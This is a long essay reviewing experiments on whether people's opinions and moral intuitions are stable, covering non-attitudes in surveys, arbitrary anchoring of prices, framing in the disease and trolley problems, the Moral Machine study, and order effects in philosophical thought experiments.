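His test with the switchers doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose 36% of people in one hypothetical population have fixed opinions and 64% toss a coin at each interview. In another, half the people lean toward yes and half toward no, and everyone gives their usual answer 80% of the time. In both populations, 32% of people switch between the first and second interviews. In the third interview, the switchers are equally likely to repeat their latest answer or reverse it, and about 24% of those who gave the same answer twice switch. The test therefore can't distinguish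 a population in which most people have no opinion from one in which everyone has one. With yes-or-no answers, telling them apart takes at least a fourth interview.

Converse replied that capable people had written the questions, and that political elites gave much more coherent answers to the same simple items. Smith finds the comparison with American elites weak, because interviewers often asked them different questions from the public and never interviewed them repeatedly. Robert Erikson reanalysed the interviews in 1979 and rejected the black-and-white model in its literal form. Smith concludes that there is a continuum from having no attitude, through loose and changeable ones, to firm ones. This seems right, and it makes the dispute partly about whether to blame the question or the respondent, since the same question may be too vague for someone with a half-formed view but clear enough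 for someone with a settled one.

It is also not certain that weak opinions are easier to move. Researchers had long assumed that wording and context would have more effect on people with less education or less interest in politics. Smith reports that Schuman and Presser usually found no such difference, though when they did, it was typically in the expected direction. The previous question can't influence someone who picks an answer at random. Context should most influence people who understand the question and form a feeling about it on the spot, as most people do when they first hear about the teleporter.

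### Putting a price on an unpleasant noise

People in the surveys about invented laws knew nothing about the subject. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, instead tested whether people have a stable value for something they have just experienced but never had to price. They played 132 people, most of them students, a thirty-second high-pitched scream through headphones. They asked one group whether, hypothetically, they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and asked another group the same question about 50 cents. They did not ask a third group this question.

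Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and went through the three lengths three times. After each answer, a computer drew a price at random. If the computer's price was above the participant's own, she heard the sound and received the computer's price. Otherwise she got neither. Her own price determined whether she listened but not how much she was paid for listening, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

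The group that had started with 50 cents asked for 59.6 cents on average, the group that had started with 10 cents asked for 39.8, and the group with no starting number asked for 43.9. But within each group, people asked for more when the duration was longer. Across all participants, prices averaged 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute, and the ratios between these prices were similar whatever number people had started with. The groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of practice. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness* because the general level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

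They suggest that a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. If an offer falls inside the range, almost anything can influence whether she accepts, but she then treats that decision as a precedent. Someone who has accepted 50 cents for half a minute will want more for a full minute.

In another experiment, participants heard three different sounds, each paired with a suggested payment. One group saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw the same amounts in reverse. By the third sound, people who started at 90 cents and had just seen 10 still asked for more (63 cents) than people who started at 10 and had just seen 90 (45 cents). If participants had treated the suggested payments as information about the sounds, the order should not have mattered, because both groups had seen all three amounts.

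If this account is right, consistent answers within one session do not show that a person had a value beforehand. Suppose a system asks someone forty questions about artificial minds in one afternoon, and a simple rule fits all her answers. She may have held that rule for years, or she may have answered the first question on a whim and kept the other thirty-nine answers consistent with it. The forty answers would look the same either way. To tell the difference, the system would have to start with a different question, either with other people like her or with her again once she had forgotten the first session.

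The starting number had no detectable effect on where students ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus. In an experiment with ordinary products, students first considered paying a sum equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The fifth with the highest numbers then offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of students valued the keyboard more than a trackball. They seem to have known which product they preferred, but not how much they wanted either. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports cases in which people did not even know whether an experience they had sampled was good or bad.

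Other teams have found much weaker effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found that the starting number had very little influence with common market goods and none with simple lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the noise in 2014. Prices moved in the same direction as before but by less, and the difference was not statistically significant. They argued that readers should be cautious about any surprising result until others have repeated it.

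The gap of 20 cents is therefore probably an overestimate. The warning about consistency is still logically valid, because a person's later answers can be consistent with an arbitrary first one, but it matters less in practice if first answers are only slightly arbitrary. We can learn little from these replications about moral questions, where people have no familiar unit such as cents for their answers.

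### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Economists face a similar problem when they try to value things that aren't bought and sold, such as clean rivers or wildlife. They often use *contingent valuation*, in which surveys ask people what they would pay for a described benefit. In a well-known study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets over oil ponds to keep migratory birds from drowning. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

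When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, the amount people said they would pay to save them rose by only a tenth. This near indifference to quantity is called *scope insensitivity*. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on the feeling, which is much the same however many birds there are.

The participants in the noise experiment did respond to quantity, and the difference in design may explain why. Each of them priced all three lengths, while each person in the bird survey saw only one number, and many people have no idea whether 20,000 is a lot of birds. Ariely and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district. The other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw one candidate at a time favoured the first, while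 those who saw both together could compare the job numbers and preferred the second.

The economist Richard Carson, a leading defender of these surveys, replied that the bird study was badly designed. It recruited people in shopping malls, and it described the three losses as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so respondents could reasonably have treated all three as small. In a 1997 review, he listed more than thirty studies that asked different groups about different quantities, and in most of them people offered more money for larger quantities.

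Carson's evidence shows that scope insensitivity is not inevitable. But many of these tests check only whether the payment rises at all, so a survey could pass even if the payment rises far too little. There is also no agreed figure for how much it should rise, since a person may sensibly care less about each additional bird.

### Practice and feedback

Carson's reply suggests that a better question can bring out a value people already have. Charles Plott, who had tried to make preference reversals go away, proposed in 1996 that experience can do the same. According to his *discovered preference hypothesis*, people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. When a task is new to them, they answer impulsively and often inconsistently. With repetition, feedback and real incentives, their choices come to reflect what they want. Later, they also take into account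 that other people are choosing sensibly.

In a study published in 2003, John List tested the effect of trading experience on people at a sports card show. He gave them one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If owning a thing doesn't change how much people want it, about half should accept. Only about 23% of ordinary collectors did, the same reluctance to trade that people show with coffee mugs. Among professional dealers, about 45% accepted. Dealers may never have had this reluctance, but List also ran an experiment to separate the two explanations and concluded that trading experience itself reduced it.

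Experience does not always work this way. Ariely and colleagues also held auctions in which students bid on how much they would be paid to listen to the unpleasant noise. The students bid in groups of six to eight and could see one another's bids. Some groups had started with a suggested payment of 10 cents and others with a dollar. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but the 10-cent and dollar groups did not move closer to each other. Someone who watched only one group might have taken the price it was settling on for the students' true value. These auctions lasted less than half an hour, and List's dealers had traded for much longer, so longer experience might have closed the gap.

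People get no practice or feedback on far-fetched cases. A collector who makes a bad swap can regret it and do better next time, but nobody has used a teleporter and learned that she was wrong about which copy was her. Even if Plott is right that people have a preference to discover, their answers to such a case belong to the first stage in his account, where he expects the most mistakes.

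## How wording and response options change moral judgments

The experiments with noises and keyboards tested how people assign numbers to things. People answering a moral question usually give a verdict instead, such as which of two programmes a government should adopt. The most famous experiment on wording used a question of this kind.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. One group read the outcomes as numbers of lives saved, and another read them as numbers of deaths.

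| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives saved** | A: 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | B: 1/3 chance that 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will (28%) |
| **Deaths** | C: 400 people will die (22%) | D: 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 will (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die, so A is the same programme as C, and B is the same as D. All four save 200 people on average. People tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and to take risks when they stand to lose, and the wording seems to determine whether they see the outcomes as gains or losses.

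The framing effect in the disease problem has been replicated many times. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with 36 groups of participants, found the effect at about half its original size. The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts this record with that of priming research, which seemed to show that holding a hot coffee or sitting at a dirty desk could change a person's moral judgments. Priming research has had major replication failures, while framing research still looks solid. So the disease problem doesn't show that any trivial influence can change people's answers.

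### Saving five people or killing one

In a standard philosophical dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half their participants "kill" wordings of such dilemmas and the other half "save" wordings that described the same outcomes. People were more likely to agree to pull the lever when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one.

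"Save the five" and "kill the one" mention different people, whereas the two versions of the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die", count the same 600 people in different ways. All the participants knew that five would live and one would die, but each wording directed their attention to half of what would happen.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, to find out how large such effects usually are. *Valence* means whether the wording is positive or negative. The paper expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. When different people read the two wordings, the pooled effect was 0.50. For a choice between two options, this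 corresponds by a standard conversion to about 61% choosing an option under one wording and 39% under the other. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original result has a *d* of about 1.2.

In 19 of the articles, the same people read both wordings. The effect in those articles was 0.67, so individuals do change their own answers, and the gaps are not just differences between groups. The 0.67 isn't directly comparable with the 0.50 because it is calculated differently.

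The published results probably overstate the effect. Small experiments with small effects were rare, and many results were at the threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if researchers or journals had discarded the rest. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 imaginary studies to fill the gap, the pooled effect fell to 0.22, or about 55% against 45%. This correction assumes that missing studies caused the gap, which is uncertain because these experiments differ so much.

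About 80% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance (I² = 80%). If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that McDonald and colleagues estimated, most of them lie between about −0.1 and 1.1. The wording would then make no difference in some experiments and a very large difference in others, so the average is a poor guide to any new question. The range of scenarios was also narrow, with more than four-fifths of the effects coming from the disease problem or a modified version of it, such as one with a different catastrophe. The evidence is therefore strong for gambles with lives but much weaker for moral judgment in general.

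### Whom a self-driving car should spare

Response options can matter even more than wording. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through an online game. The player sees a self-driving car about to crash and picks one of two outcomes, one in which the car swerves and one in which it stays on course. The possible victims vary in age, sex, fitness, social status and number, among other things, and the researchers estimated each factor's influence by averaging over the others. Players spared the young more often than the elderly by 49 percentage points, or in roughly three choices out of four. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly.

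In 2017, a German ethics commission proposed banning any distinction between victims based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues wrote that the proposal "clearly clashes" with the preference for sparing the young, and that policymakers who gave children no special status should prepare for a backlash.

But no player could tell the car to ignore age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars. Some had to choose which group the car should kill, and 87.7% of them would save women over men. Others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did. On age, 77.3% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

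People with stable preferences could produce these results. Suppose a woman's first choice is that cars ignore sex, her second that they save women, and her third that they save men. She will say "save women" if she must favor one sex, and "treat them equally" if that option is offered. The forced choice measures which of the two unequal policies people dislike less. A large majority for one side means most people lean that way, but they may lean only slightly. Bigman and Gray point out that if the game had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this wouldn't mean that people want racist cars.

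The distinction matters if someone uses the answers to build a program. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes converting the Moral Machine's scenarios into comparative costs as the first step towards a model that can make these decisions ethically. Such a model would learn to favour women if trained on the forced choices, and to ignore sex if trained on the answers with three options.

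Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), objected that the third option was itself a frame, because only the first two mentioned killing. They suggested an equally valid wording in which the car would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In a second study, Bigman and Gray had used a wording between these extremes, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 points lower on half the questions, although the participants also came from a different panel. Support stayed above 90% for sex and fell to 61% for age.

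Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each factor after the game. The midpoint of the slider meant no preference, and nothing on the page mentioned killing. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was the midpoint, but for age most players still favoured the young. Social status was the only factor on which the slider settings clearly contradicted the choices. Players had favoured high-status people in the game but now favoured equal treatment. Each slider started near the position implied by the player's own choices, which may have influenced the setting, just as a suggested payment influenced people's prices for an unpleasant noise. The pattern was similar among players who had moved the relevant slider, but they may not have moved it far, so this only partly removes the worry.

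"Equally" is also ambiguous. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, "treat them equally" doesn't specify what it should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced the vague option with one of three definite rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Every option now stated the killing explicitly. The 102 participants chose the impartial rule in 90% of answers on sex and 74% on social status, but only 41% on age. Staying on course was the most popular rule (76%) and alternating the least (61%). The sample was small, but the answers on age suggest that some people who endorse equal treatment do not want what it would involve.

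The preference for ignoring sex appeared in every version of the question that allowed it, while the majority view on age depended on the question. Awad and colleagues say the different methods may measure a single stable set of preferences in different ways, or may bring out "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". Stable preferences are enough to explain the results for sex. Unsettled preferences are the more plausible explanation for age, although nobody put all these questions to the same people.

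### From a changed answer to a wrong answer

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects undermine trust in moral intuitions. His target was *moral intuitionism*, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any supporting argument. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, then those intuitions need support from an inference.
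2. Moral intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing effects influence moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know this.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances need support from an inference.

The second step relies on consistency. If someone judges that pulling the lever is wrong when the case is worded one way and right when it is worded another way, and the wording makes no moral difference, then at least one of her judgments is mistaken, though we don't need to know which.

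Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that it matters how often framing changes people's judgments. A method can make some errors and still be reliable enough to trust, as eyesight is. To estimate how often judgments change, she subtracts the percentage of people who make a judgment under one frame from the percentage who make it under the other. If 90% call an act right under frame A and 20% do under frame B, 70% would have answered differently under the other frame. In the published experiments she collected, the average difference was about 20 points, so about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a justified belief, and 20% is well below that.

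Her figure leaves out the experiments described so far, the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's dilemmas, because they asked people what to do and not what was morally right. Most of the effects she included are order effects, and the rest mainly concern whether the person in the story is "you" or somebody else. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, say their results show that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. But their pooled effect of 0.50 corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided, almost the same as hers, and their corrected effect corresponds to only 10.

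They have a better objection to the calculation itself, which is that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. Some people may change their answers in the opposite direction from the majority, and these changes cancel out in the totals. If p and q are the shares who agree under the two wordings, then

|p − q| ≤ share who would switch ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

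In the disease problem, the share of people who would change their answer if the wording changed could be anywhere from 50% to 94%. If 60% choose an option under one wording and 40% choose it under the other, that share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Demaree-Cotton's 80% is therefore the largest share of people who could have kept the same answer.

One of the experiments in her table shows that total agreement can stay almost the same even when many people's answers change. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether a traveller is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among people without philosophical training, 19% said yes when the traveller was "you" and 53% when he was "Jim". Among philosophers, agreement fell from 36% to 9%. In a survey with equal numbers of both groups, total agreement would have risen only from 27.5% to 31%, although at least three in ten people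 would have changed their answer.

However, if exactly one verdict is correct, the error rate from switching is only half the share of people who switch. If 20% of people would switch, each of them is right under one wording and wrong under the other, so switching makes 10% of all answers wrong across both wordings. To reach Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% through switching alone, 90% of people would have to switch. His argument therefore needs either a stricter standard or other sources of error.

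McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* that framing would be a problem even if it affected only a minority of judgments, and they think that less error is tolerable when more is at stake. Everyday judgments may also be subject to several frames at once. If three frames acted independently and each had a 20% chance of changing a person's answer, all three would leave the answer unchanged only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Demaree-Cotton considers this objection and says that nobody has yet measured how frames combine.

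The 80% of people who give the same answer under both wordings may still be wrong, so Demaree-Cotton claims too much when she treats 80% of judgments staying the same as meaning that 80% are reliable.

She has good reason to doubt that framing undermines moral intuitions in general. The experiments mostly use strange and difficult dilemmas, and studies outside ethics find that framing has less effect on strongly held attitudes. A belief that torturing a child is wrong would probably survive any change in wording. But this defence is much weaker for intuitions about unfamiliar or close cases, because she expects framing to affect those most.

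### When a shift can be reasonable

Sinnott-Armstrong also assumes that the two wordings make no relevant difference. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that two logically equivalent descriptions can still convey different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and listeners infer that it was. Sher and McKenzie call this *information leakage*. Someone who responds differently to the two descriptions may be making sensible use of this extra information.

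This explanation works best when a speaker describes a single option, as when the doctor mentions only the failure rate. It is harder to apply to the disease problem, where the speaker describes both programmes in the same terms, because a hint that both are good would not by itself be a reason to prefer A to B.

In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel proposed a different explanation for the framing effect in the disease problem. People may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the first program better than the second. The effect disappeared when Mandel added the word "exactly". But Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test and found the effect even with "exactly", so this misreading probably isn't the main cause.

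Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point about stories that use "you". People know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, which could justify a different verdict. That is a fair reason not to count the difference as an error, but it doesn't explain why philosophers and other people moved in opposite directions. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to make such arguments case by case, and that a shift between wordings that really are equivalent still counts against reliability.

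The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some shifts in judgment even when the wording conveys no new information. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon prefers the sacrifice to abandoning the expedition when he thinks of it as obeying the goddess Artemis, but he prefers to abandon the expedition when he thinks of the sacrifice as murdering his daughter. He knows that both descriptions refer to the same act. Bermúdez argues that Agamemnon need not be irrational, because each description draws his attention to something he values.

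This explanation fits the trolley dilemma well. "Save the five" and "kill the one" both accurately describe the same choice, and many people care both about rescuing others and about not killing. The explanation fits the disease problem much less well, because a person who values saving lives and a person who values preventing deaths want the same thing.

Agamemnon also has both descriptions in mind, while Petrinovich and O'Neill gave each participant only one wording. Someone who reads only about saving the five may think too little about killing the one, and might answer differently after reading both descriptions. Each of her answers would reflect something she cares about, but at most one could be her verdict on the whole case.

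## How the order of thought experiments changes judgments

Judging one case can direct a person's attention in the next, much as wording does. Someone who has just imagined pushing a man to his death may notice a death in the next story that she would otherwise have overlooked. Much of the evidence comes from *experimental philosophy*, in which researchers present philosophers' imaginary cases to ordinary people and analyse the answers statistically. The field developed in the early 2000s, partly to check philosophers' claims about what everyone would say.

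### Does Mr. Truetemp know the temperature?

In 1990 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a surgeon who implants a device in the head of a man called Mr. Truetemp. The device measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the reading. He is unaware of the device, never checks a thermometer, and accepts these thoughts without question. At one moment he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and he is right. The question is whether he knows that it is 104 degrees.

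Lehrer thought Truetemp clearly does not know the temperature. The case is a test of *reliabilism*, the theory that a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and a reliable process produced her belief. Truetemp meets all three conditions, so if he lacks knowledge, reliabilism is false.

In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) suspected that readers' verdicts depend on what they have just read. Lehrer discusses clear cases of knowledge shortly before he introduces the Truetemp case, which may seem a weaker example of knowledge after them than it would alone.

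In one study, students read four stories in various orders, and researchers analysed the answers of 220 of them. In the study's version of Truetemp, a falling rock rewires the brain of a man called Charles, and the students rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that he knows his room is at 71 degrees. Another story describes a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor has read in a leading journal that mixing two floor cleaners produces a poisonous gas, and she warns a janitor who is mixing them. A third describes someone who clearly lacks knowledge. Dave has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, and he happens to be right, but his feelings are right only about half the time.

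Average agreement that Charles knows was 2.8 when his story came first, 2.4 when it came after the story about the chemist, and 3.2 when it came after the one about the coin. Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers who use intuitions "can no longer rest comfortably in their armchairs".

The statistical support for this conclusion was weak. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) points out that chance would produce differences this large about 4% to 5% of the time, and that results so close to the usual cut-off for significance often fail to replicate. He had found the study convincing anyway because its prediction seemed so natural. The prediction also follows from Zaller and Feldman's model of survey answers.

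The original order effect did not hold up well in later experiments. Ziółkowski (2019), in *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, repeated the experiment once in Polish and twice in English, and found no effect of order. He called the three failures "not decisive" because he could have missed a small effect. Ziółkowski and colleagues then ran a much larger version with 1,626 people. Average agreement was 3.61 for Charles's story alone, 3.47 after the chemist's story and 3.53 after the coin story. The last two groups differed by 0.06 points, compared with 0.8 in the original study.

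### Clear cases and confidence

Swain and colleagues thought their result raised doubts about thought experiments in general. Wright (2010), in *On intuitional stability*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from similar experiments. She asked students whether the person in each story knows, yes or no, and how confident they were in their answers. Their answers about Truetemp changed with the order of the stories, but their answers about clear cases, such as the chemist and the coin, stayed the same, and they were more confident about those. If confidence tracks stability, it can help people tell which of their own judgments to distrust.

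Ziółkowski and colleagues repeated the Truetemp parts of Wright's two experiments, with 740 and 555 people. Besides the clear cases, one of the experiments used a well-known story about a woman who sees a barn from her car. The barn is real, but every other "barn" in the area is a painted front for a film set. The table gives the percentage of people who said that the Truetemp character knows the temperature.

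| | Truetemp alone | After clear knowledge | After the coin | After the barn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Falling rock, Wright** | – | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| **Falling rock, repeat** | 39% | 41% | 57% | 52% |
| **Brain surgery, Wright** | – | 57% | 84% | – |
| **Brain surgery, repeat** | 61% | 65% | 68% | – |

Presenting a clear case of knowledge first made no real difference to people's judgments in either replication. So the order of Lehrer's examples probably did not sway his readers. The barn case had the opposite effect from the one Wright found.

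The coin raised the share who attributed knowledge from 39% to 57% in the falling-rock version. Ziółkowski and colleagues tentatively attribute this to chance, because the same story showed no such effect when people answered on a five-point scale, and because the rise in the brain-surgery version was not significant. But chance would rarely produce an 18-point gap in groups of that size. The share in the brain-surgery version also rose, by about 8 points, and the two results are close enough to be estimates of a single effect of around 13 points. A modest order effect that appears only when people must answer yes or no therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as chance.

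The largest difference between the repeats was unrelated to order. When participants read Truetemp alone, 39% of one group attributed knowledge to the man hit by a rock, and 61% of another group attributed it to the man with the implant. Judging the two men differently would not necessarily be inconsistent, since a surgeon designed the implant to be accurate while the rock was not designed at all, and that difference might matter.

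Wright's finding that confidence is linked to stability is also less secure than it was. It relied on comparing judgments that changed with order to judgments that did not, and her main example of a judgment that changed has since been found to change much less. The replications did not measure confidence, so whether she was right about the link remains open. Her observation that judgments about clear cases are stable is probably safe, though they might appear stable simply because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

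### Pulling a lever after pushing a man

The best-established order effects come from trolley dilemmas. In the lever case from the wording experiments, a person can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge case, she can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. People are much more willing to accept pulling the lever than pushing the man.

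Several teams have given people both cases, varying the order, and found consistent results. People who have just judged the footbridge case are more likely to say that pulling the lever is wrong. Judging the lever case first has much less effect on judgments about pushing, and essentially none in many of the studies Knobe reviews. Petrinovich and O'Neill found the same one-way pattern when they replaced the footbridge case with one in which a surgeon could kill one person and use that person's organs to save five.

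In 2012, Alex Wiegmann, Yasmina Okan and Jonas Nagel proposed a general rule that order affects judgments about an action only when people normally accept that action and have just judged another that they think is wrong. They found this pattern in an experiment with trolley dilemmas.

One possible explanation is that people want their answers to match. Someone who has said that it is wrong to kill the man on the bridge to save five may feel she has to say the same about the man on the side track. If she starts by approving of pulling the lever, matching her answers would mean accepting the push, and her reaction against pushing may be too strong for that. The asymmetry would then arise because the push case is clearer to her than the lever case.

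Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann offered a more specific explanation in 2014. Pulling the lever starts two chains of events, one that saves the five and one that kills the man on the side track, so a person can think mostly about the rescue and only a little about the death. Pushing the man off the footbridge starts a single chain, in which the push kills him and his body stops the trolley, so she can't think about the rescue without thinking about the death. When she then considers the lever, she sees that the man on the side track is in a similar position, and gives his death more attention than she otherwise would. Seeing the lever case first does little to change judgments about the footbridge, because people already pay attention to the death there.

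Wiegmann and Waldmann tested their explanation with a case in which the agent pushes three people out of the trolley's way, which causes another person's death. People tend to accept this action, much as they accept pulling the lever. If people only wanted their answers to match, judging the footbridge case first should have made them judge this rescue more harshly too. But the saving and the killing are not on separate causal chains here, so Wiegmann and Waldmann predicted no order effect, and they found none. The result favours their explanation, although an experiment of ordinary size could miss a small effect.

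Philosophers have particular reason to worry about the *loop case*, which Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced in the 1980s. It is like the lever case, except that the side track curves back towards the five, so the diverted trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it. Thomson thought an extra stretch of track could make no moral difference. If diverting the trolley is permissible here, it can be permissible to use a person's death as a means of saving others, which an influential moral principle forbids.

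In 2012 Matthew Liao and colleagues asked people about the loop case after either the ordinary lever case or the footbridge case. People were more willing to approve of diverting the trolley after the lever case. The loop case resembles both, since the agent pulls a lever, as in the lever case, but needs the man's body to stop the trolley, as in the footbridge case. The case people read first seems to determine which resemblance they notice. A philosopher who presents the lever case before the loop is therefore likely to get more agreement than one who starts with the footbridge, and neither order is obviously neutral.

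The order of the stories has much clearer effects on judgments about the trolley lever than on judgments about Truetemp, even though a man whose brain can read the temperature is at least as far-fetched as a runaway trolley. Strangeness alone therefore doesn't explain these effects. Divided opinion isn't enough either, since people are deeply divided about Truetemp and the chemist's story still doesn't change their judgments. An earlier case apparently has to draw attention to something in the later one that people would otherwise have given little weight.

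### What expertise does

Defenders of thought experiments often argue that philosophers are better at judging them than students or people recruited online, because philosophers have spent years comparing such cases and should be harder to sway.

In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order of moral cases changes how people judge them. They presented pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some pairs contrasted killing as a means with killing as a side effect, as the trolley cases do. Others contrasted causing harm with allowing it, or a careless act that ends badly with the same act ending well. The order effects were about the same size in all three groups.

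The researchers then asked about general principles, such as whether using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. The philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the cases. This is more worrying than a changed judgment about a single case, because philosophers use principles to decide new cases.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more reflection would reduce order and framing effects. Using trolley dilemmas and a version of the disease problem, they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variations on the story and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce either effect, and philosophers were as susceptible as other academics. Those who said they were experts on these specific issues did no better, nor did those who said they had held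 a stable opinion before the experiment.

That last result seems to conflict with Wright's claim that people can tell which of their intuitions are stable. But Wright mainly compared different cases, while Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared different people judging the same case. It may be that everyone feels surer about the chemist case than about the Truetemp case, and is right to, while people who feel sure about the lever case are no harder to sway than people who don't.

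The test of reflection was fairly mild, since a pause in a questionnaire gives a philosopher much less time to think than the months she may spend on a paper, when she can also reconsider her first answer in light of her last. But the experiments do undermine the idea that training makes philosophers' immediate reactions to these cases immune to order. Markus Kneer and colleagues, whose work Knobe describes, tried four ways of making ordinary people reflect more on other philosophical cases, including a forced delay, a payment and a request to justify their answers. None of them changed people's intuitions. If a little extra thought usually doesn't change people's answers, it is unsurprising that it doesn't remove an order effect.

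### Learning from the earlier case

An earlier case can also give someone a good reason to change her mind. If she considers the footbridge first and then realizes that the man on the side track will die just as surely as the man on the bridge, her harsher view of the lever may be an improvement. Philosophers present series of cases to give people such reasons.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood developed this reply in 2017. They distinguish an *updating effect*, in which a person's view of one case changes after she considers another, from a true *ordering effect*, in which people who have considered all the same cases end up with different views because they saw them in a different order. Many experiments on order show only an updating effect, because they compare people who have read the footbridge case with people who have not read it yet. People learn by updating on new information,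 so if updating were enough to make a judgment unreliable, almost everything people believe from experience would be unreliable too.

Reasonable updating could produce the one-way pattern. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that pulling the lever is wrong, and the footbridge case gives her a reason that doubles the odds. Her confidence rises to 67%. Suppose she is also 95% sure that pushing the man is wrong, and the lever case gives her an equally strong reason in the other direction, which halves the odds. Her confidence falls only to about 90%. The two cases have influenced each other equally, but an experimenter would see a large shift in her judgment about the lever and almost none in her judgment about the footbridge.

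In this kind of updating, however, the order should stop mattering once a person has all the evidence. Doubling the odds and then halving them gives the same result as halving them and then doubling them. People who saw the footbridge case first and people who saw the lever case first should therefore agree in the end, if they can revise their earlier answers. Most trolley experiments do not test this, because participants answer the questions in order and never go back.

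Schwitzgebel and Cushman's questions about principles come closer to testing Horne and Livengood's reply. All the philosophers had read the same cases before answering these questions, yet their answers still depended on the order. The reply explains why someone might reasonably judge the lever case differently after reading the footbridge case, but it doesn't justify the difference that remained after they had read them all. A defender could say that the philosophers were using their earlier verdicts, which differed, as evidence. But then the verdict a philosopher happened to give first would affect the principle she accepted, much as a suggested price affected later prices for the unpleasant noise.

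### Knobe's case for stability

Joshua Knobe, one of the founders of experimental philosophy, expected research to find a great deal of instability. By 2021 he had concluded that people's philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable from one situation to another. (He makes the same claim about demographic groups, but a difference between groups is disagreement and not instability.) Apart from Truetemp, his main evidence comes from attempts to change moral judgments through disgust or through more reflective thinking:

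| What the researchers changed | Original effect (*d*) | Later effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Washing hands after a disgusting film scene | 0.85, towards milder judgments | 0.01 |
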